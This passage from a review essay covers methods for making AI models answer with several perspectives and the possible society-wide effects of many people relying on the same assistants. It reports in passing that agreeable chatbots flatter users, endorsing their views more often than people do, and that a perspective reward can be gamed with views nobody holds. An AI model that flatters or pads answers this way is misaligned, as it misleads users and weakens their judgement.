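Here $C$ is the share of reference perspectives the answer covers, $U$ is the share of its listed perspectives that are distinct, and $F$ is a small bonus for the right layout. The weight $w_1$ is five times $w_2$, so coverage matters most. Suppose the reference perspectives on the voting age are 14, 16, 17, 18 and a referendum. An answer that argues for 16, for 18, for 18 again in other words, and for a referendum covers three of the five, so $C$ is 0.6. Three of its four listed perspectives are distinct, so $U$ is 0.75. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

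Without the uniqueness term, the model learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. With it, the length levelled off. The table shows coverage scores on Fu and colleagues' own test, which runs to 100, and on an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which runs to 1:

| Model | Own test | Outside benchmark | Its political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 | 0.265 |
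| Qwen3-8B, after OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 | 0.376 |

A small model came close to a far larger one without needing to be told to give several views. It beat GPT-5.4 only on the test that resembled its training, and it still missed more than half of people's views on the outside benchmark. An AI model graded that benchmark, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that a similar grader badly overrated one model on political questions.

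The bigger problem is that an AI model wrote the reference perspectives, which people then checked. Fu and colleagues warn that the set may favour the values of majority groups. The reward also does not depend on accuracy or on stating the weight of evidence, so a model can add a perspective that nobody holds without losing any reward, as long as it differs from the others. This training could teach false balance on settled questions such as vaccine safety, so a developer would first need to decide which questions to use it on.

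### Several models answering together

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) left the main model unchanged and added six smaller ones, each trained on news or social media from the American left, centre or right. Each small model writes a comment on the user's question. The main model can then summarise all the comments, pick the one that fits a perspective the user asked for, or answer separately using each comment and average the results, weighting them by, for example, each party's share of registered voters.

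On average, the summaries covered 68.5% more of the relevant values than the comparison methods did, and human judges more often rated them as more pluralistic. A developer can also add a neglected community's perspective by training one small model, without retraining the main one. But each question requires seven models instead of one, which makes answers slower and more expensive. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a version of this system scored 39.2, the same as GPT-5.4 with a simple instruction.

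Whoever selects the communities decides which perspectives the system includes. Left, centre and right are a reasonable start for American politics, but would help little with a dispute between religious traditions. Jiang and colleagues warn that a team of models may add little variety if its members share the same training, and all six small models here began as copies of one Mistral model. The main model also writes the final summary, so its slant can affect how much space each comment gets.

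### Rules written with public input

The public can also help write the rules a model learns from. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this with an Anthropic model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. As *C3AI* (2025) describes the process, members of the public proposed guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

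Public rules give people outside the company some influence, and anyone can read and dispute them, which is hard to do with thousands of separate ratings. The majority still has an advantage, because a principle that 60% of participants support governs the model's answers to everyone. But participants are voting on rules instead of answers, and people who disagree about the voting age may agree that a model should present both sides.

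The organisers keep a good deal of control because they choose the participants and the threshold for accepting a guideline. In this project, four of the paper's authors also turned the public's statements into principles. Adopting a principle doesn't guarantee that the model follows it, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow individual principles.

OpenAI has used public input more cautiously. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. As with its earlier pilot studies, the company decided what to do with the answers.

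### Letting users choose the perspective

Steerable models avoid some of these problems by letting each user decide how the model answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no method of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, and that someone with several unusual preferences gets a model that matches none of them. A model that learned each user's preferences could serve that person without changing anyone else's answers.

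A system that lets users choose a perspective would have to represent it accurately, which has proved difficult. Feng and colleagues asked models to predict the most common survey answer among groups such as Republicans or people with a particular level of education. ChatGPT was right 53.1% of the time alone and 56.4% with help from six small models. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a user who asks for a conservative's view and gets a caricature is worse off than one who gets a good summary of both sides. The company would also still decide which perspectives to offer, and most people would want it to exclude some, such as those that promote hatred.

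The main objection is that people will choose a model that agrees with them and never hear anything else. The review by Ghosh and colleagues gives some grounds for concern, citing a 2026 study in which agreeable chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did. Users trusted these chatbots more, became surer that they were right, and were less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. If people prefer agreement, competition will encourage companies to provide it.

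But those chatbots agreed with their users even without a political setting. Ordinary post-training can produce flattery because raters reward it, so banning steerable models would not remove the problem. Steering can also expose people to opposing arguments. Someone who supports lowering the voting age to 16 can ask for the best case against it, and Zhu and colleagues found that arguing with a model that took the other side moved people towards that side.

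The danger depends largely on how the perspective is chosen and how long it lasts. A user who asks for a socialist's view of one tax proposal knows what they are getting. A permanent setting is riskier because the user may forget it. A model that infers a user's politics from old conversations is riskier still because the user never made a choice. OpenAI's rule against adopting a viewpoint based on a guess addresses this last case. For permanent settings, a company could keep factual answers the same for everyone, show which perspective is active, and link to the opposing case beside each political answer. Many users would probably ignore the link, as they can ignore the second half of a balanced answer.

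## Effects on the beliefs of a whole society

Experiments on individual users can miss effects that appear only when millions of people rely on the same few assistants. Someone who follows an accurate assistant will be right more often than before. But if everyone follows it, they will all make the same mistakes, and there may be nobody left to point them out.

### How good advice can make a majority less reliable

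In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out why independent judgement is useful to a group. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right more often than a single member. The chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether voting at 16 builds a lasting habit, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has a probability of

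$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98.$$

Now suppose that all 101 people adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Switching is reasonable for each person, because their own accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, because 101 copies of one answer contain no more information than one copy.

The result changes if only some people follow the assistant and the others keep judging for themselves:

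| People who follow the assistant | Average person's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| 51 | 75% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

A few followers help the group, because the assistant deserves more weight than one person. The ideal weight for an independent voter is proportional to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. That gives 2.20 for the assistant and 0.41 for each person, so the assistant should count for about five votes. With 20 followers, it has nearly four times that many votes. With 51, the others can't outvote it even if they all agree, but the harm to the group occurs before that point.

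Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, considers large groups in which each person follows an "opinion leader" with probability $\pi$. With two options and voters who are right 60% of the time, the majority is still almost certain to be right in a large enough group if $\pi$ is below one-sixth. Above that threshold, when the leader is wrong, the majority is too. If the leader is no more accurate than the voters, the correlation between any two votes is $\pi^2$, so the threshold corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03, which could easily go undetected in a survey.

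The 98% overstates how reliable the majority would be without AI, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that people who never speak to one another still share evidence, concepts and a language, so their mistakes tend to coincide. It rejects as untenable the conclusion that very large groups are infallible. Estlund's *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* adds that having an opinion leader doesn't by itself determine whether votes are independent. The assistant's effect probably depends most on what it replaces. If all 101 people previously believed one newspaper that was right 70% of the time, switching to the assistant would make both the individuals and the majority right more often.

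The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether voting at a young age builds a habit of voting. Whether 16-year-olds deserve the vote may not be such a question.

Using several assistants could restore some of the lost independence. If the 101 people divided almost equally among three assistants, each right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 97% of the time if the assistants' errors were independent, but only 90% if they always erred together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured this for three language-model votes on trading decisions. Independent votes would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time, but the actual figure was 59.9%. The correlation was 0.96, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Trading signals are a narrow test, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results suggest that models may differ more on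 political and moral questions.

### Who produces the knowledge that everyone copies

People who copy a good answer also stop producing the evidence that went into it. Anthropologists call a related puzzle Rogers' paradox. In a changing world, copying others saves the effort of finding things out, so copiers do well while they are rare. As they multiply, more of them copy one another's outdated information, until copying works no better than learning for oneself and the population is no better off than before anyone copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) extends this kind of model to a society where people copy AI systems and AI systems copy text that other AI systems wrote.

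*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a bleaker result. In its economic model, people need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to make good decisions. Investors, for example, need to know how bonds work and how much risk they can tolerate. Studying teaches them both, and some of the general knowledge spreads to other people.

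An assistant that recommends a suitable investment removes much of an investor's reason to study. The investor makes a better decision today but adds less to general knowledge. Studying is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge, so the next generation studies even less. If people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the recommendations are accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. A moderately accurate assistant can therefore leave society better off than a very accurate one.

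Acemoglu and colleagues consider making AI recommendations less precise to preserve people's incentive to learn. That would be hard to defend to someone who lost money because of it. A better remedy is to help people share what they have learned, which in the paper's model always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that the result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI advice, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate the second objection by mentioning AI's part in designing new proteins. In one version of their model, AI generates useful data of its own, and general knowledge falls to a low level instead of vanishing.

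Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25%, according to the critique. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research attributing the decline to people asking AI instead. They report a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Neither finding shows that programmers or readers now know less. A site can lose many repetitive questions without losing much knowledge, so the harm is probably smaller than the fall in activity suggests.

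### Why a community may need temporary disagreement

A community can also stop looking for an answer too early. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, studied this with computer models in which researchers choose between two options, such as an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better. Each researcher uses whichever treatment looks better and learns from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone abandons the new treatment, they get no more evidence about it.

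In a simplified example of this danger, the old treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one for 55%. Ten doctors each try the new one on ten patients and give it up if fewer than half recover. If the doctors pool their results, there is a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover and all ten doctors stop. If they judge only by their own patients, each has a 26% chance of stopping, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in 500,000. Those who continue may later collect enough evidence to convince the others.

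Zollman found that communities in which everyone sees everyone else's results agree sooner, but more often on the wrong answer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he argued that disagreement helps only if it is temporary. Researchers who are both poorly connected and very stubborn may never agree on the better treatment.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance when the options are nearly equal and the researchers are few and have small samples. On easier problems, sharing everything does no harm and is faster. Frey and Šešelja changed other assumptions, such as how scientists choose which theory to pursue, and got very different results. There are also ways to keep an unpopular idea under investigation without hiding results from anyone. For example, a funding agency could pay two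 of the ten doctors to continue.

This research is therefore a weak argument for giving people less information, but a stronger one for protecting some research from the prevailing opinion. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) and *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) both cite Zollman's paper, but the researchers he describes benefit from disagreement because it makes them gather different evidence. An assistant that lists five theories doesn't provide that benefit unless someone tests the unpopular ones.

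### Knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, modelled what happens when AI makes common knowledge cheaper to obtain than rare knowledge. The model represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with widely held ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. Each of 25 people repeatedly chooses among three options:

- pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, like someone who reads the book
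- pay less for an AI sample from near the middle, like someone who reads a summary
- learn nothing new.

The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent samples. People earn more when their sample brings that picture closer to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable as others neglect it, which gives people a reason to go back to the book.

In Peterson's main simulation, the reward was not enough to keep the public's picture close to the true curve when AI samples were cheaper than full ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the picture and the curve was 0.09 when both kinds of sample cost the same, 0.22 when AI samples were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

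These figures depend heavily on the simulation's settings. The simulated AI omitted everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which in an ordinary bell curve is almost half of all knowledge. When it omitted only knowledge beyond two standard deviations, the harm was minimal. The harm was also smaller when people noticed the value of rare knowledge sooner. The narrowing got steadily worse only when each new generation mistook the knowledge it inherited for everything there was to know. Otherwise, the public lost knowledge at the extremes and then the narrowing stopped.

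The curve also represents everything in its tails as part of the truth. But in reality, rare beliefs include both neglected medical findings and the belief that the earth is flat, and a society gains nothing from keeping the flat-earth belief in general circulation.

Web search could create a faster version of the loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that models' answers became less varied when they retrieved their own earlier writing. Something similar could happen through human authors. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and write an article based on the list, and AI assistants would then find and use that article. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't help, since a person wrote the article. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results create the same problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

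### The lock-in hypothesis

In Peterson's model, people lose sight of unusual ideas. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worry about a population becoming certain of something false and no longer responding to evidence. Their mathematical model has one AI and many people who are all estimating the same quantity:

1. Each person gathers some evidence and tells the AI what they believe.
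2. The AI combines these beliefs and gives everyone the result.
3. Each person treats the result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier belief.
4. The AI learns from the new, more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

With $N-1$ people, the loop feeds on itself if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each person and $\lambda_2$ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. With 100 people, a trust of 0.1 in each direction puts the group exactly at the threshold. Below the threshold, beliefs approach the truth as evidence accumulates. Above it, confidence grows so fast that new evidence stops mattering, and the chance of settling on exactly the right value is zero.

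The proof doesn't show how wrong the final belief will be, so the result may be less serious than it sounds. A group that settles on 50.1 when the truth is 50 has locked in a falsehood by this definition. The model also has a problem with large groups. With a million people, a trust of 0.001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in, so almost any popular assistant would cause it unless trust fell as the group grew. Qiu and colleagues expect trust to fall, since a friend's opinion can influence someone more than a huge poll. They also note that people check facts and that AI has sources of knowledge other than its users' beliefs, both of which work against the loop.

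The researchers then simulated the loop using written opinions. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. But the researchers had told them to trust the authority and given them no new evidence from the world. Copies of one model may also agree with one another more readily than people do.

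Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT models and about 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' own messages. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study, as the hypothesis predicts if each update was trained on data from more recent users.

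This is early evidence, as the paper acknowledges. In an analysis of the most active users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. An update can also change what people use a model for without changing what they believe. If a new version were better at marking essays, for example, more users might paste in similar essays.

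### What researchers have measured in models and writers

If knowledge is collapsing, the range of claims in models' answers should be shrinking. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found the opposite. They put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 models, divided the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their score, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species, is

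$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one claim accounts for 97% of the total and the other three for 1% each, the score is only about 1.2.

Variety had grown in most model families since late 2022. GPT-5 had the highest average variety score of the models, 2,621, but a collection of up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic scored 3,110. Letting models retrieve web pages before answering increased variety considerably. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia more closely than they matched Wikipedia in the local language.

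These results are evidence against a general collapse in the variety of what models can produce, but they don't show that users see more variety, because users don't ask about the same topic in 200 ways. Errors also raise the score, since each new falsehood counts as another claim. Wright and colleagues found that small models were more varied than large ones and suggest that large models memorise more. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, so researchers need to measure accuracy alongside variety.

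Human writing shows clearer signs of homogenisation. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, and others wrote alone. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians, and made the Indians' essays more like the Americans'. They also led Indian participants to describe their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The study involved few people and short texts, and a person can describe Diwali as an outsider might without coming to think of it differently.

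AI can also change how readers understand a writer's opinions. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. They could then edit versions that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had produced from their opinions. They changed only 23% of these AI paragraphs, and 63% of the time they preferred the AI paragraph to their own. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

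When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, but less angry. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics in the study, such as confidence, because AI changed how weak writers came across more than it changed how strong writers did. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them about the effect didn't make them edit more, and telling the model to preserve their position didn't significantly reduce it. Training a system to choose less distorted paragraphs helped, but writers liked the results less.

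If this happens across social media, readers could come to think the public is more extreme than it is, even if no writer has changed their mind. Counting different opinions would not reveal this, because each person would still be on the same side as before.

### Which predictions have come true

| Prediction | In theory or simulation | In real models or people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors make majorities less reliable | Yes, if the errors are correlated enough | Seen in AI votes on trading, not in electorates |
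| People share less knowledge when AI answers their questions | Yes | Seen on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia |
| People's writing becomes more alike | Not the main subject of these models | Seen in experiments |
| The range of available claims keeps shrinking | Yes, under some settings | Variety in models' claims has mostly grown but remains below web search |
| A population becomes certain of a falsehood and stops responding to evidence | Yes, above a threshold of trust | Not seen; mixed signs of less variety in users' messages |

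Most of the empirical evidence covers early steps in the predicted chains. People ask AI instead of one another and write more alike with its help, and earlier experiments showed that they adopt some of its opinions. No study reviewed here has followed a whole population from those steps to a loss of knowledge or a fixed false belief. The lack of such a study is weak evidence that these outcomes won't happen, because assistants have been popular for only a few years and the outcome in Peterson's model takes several generations of users or systems.

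### Measuring a society's epistemic health

A society's epistemic health is how well its members, separately and together, form accurate beliefs and correct their mistakes. Variety of opinion is a poor measure of it. A country where half the population thinks vaccines cause autism has more variety than one where almost nobody does, but its epistemic health is no better. Agreement is also a poor measure, because a population can agree on a mistake.

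For factual questions, researchers could ask a large panel to predict outcomes that will be clear within a year, such as whether unemployment will rise. They would record which assistant each person uses, then calculate how often individuals were right, how often the majority was right and how often users of the same assistant made the same mistake. They need all three measures because, as the Condorcet example shows, individuals can become more accurate while the majority becomes less accurate, and shared mistakes would explain the difference.

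How quickly a society corrects its errors also matters, because the lock-in hypothesis is about people who no longer respond to evidence. Researchers could test this using the corrected study on whether early voting builds a lasting habit. A year after such a correction, they could check how many assistants still repeat the original finding and whether their users believe it. They could also count how many people still produce original evidence on the subject, since a population can give accurate answers for years by copying research that nobody is updating.

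Researchers can't measure the accuracy of people's values, but they can measure how accurately people understand what others think. They could ask supporters of letting 16-year-olds vote how extreme their opponents are, then compare the answers with what the opponents say about themselves. They could also test whether each side can explain the other's reasons, since Mill thought people needed to be able to do this to understand their own. A widening gap between what people believe and what others think they believe would be a bad sign even if nobody's opinion had changed.

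All of these measures need a comparison, because people often shared false beliefs before they had AI. The best available comparison may be between similar towns, schools or workplaces that adopt an assistant at different times, in random order.
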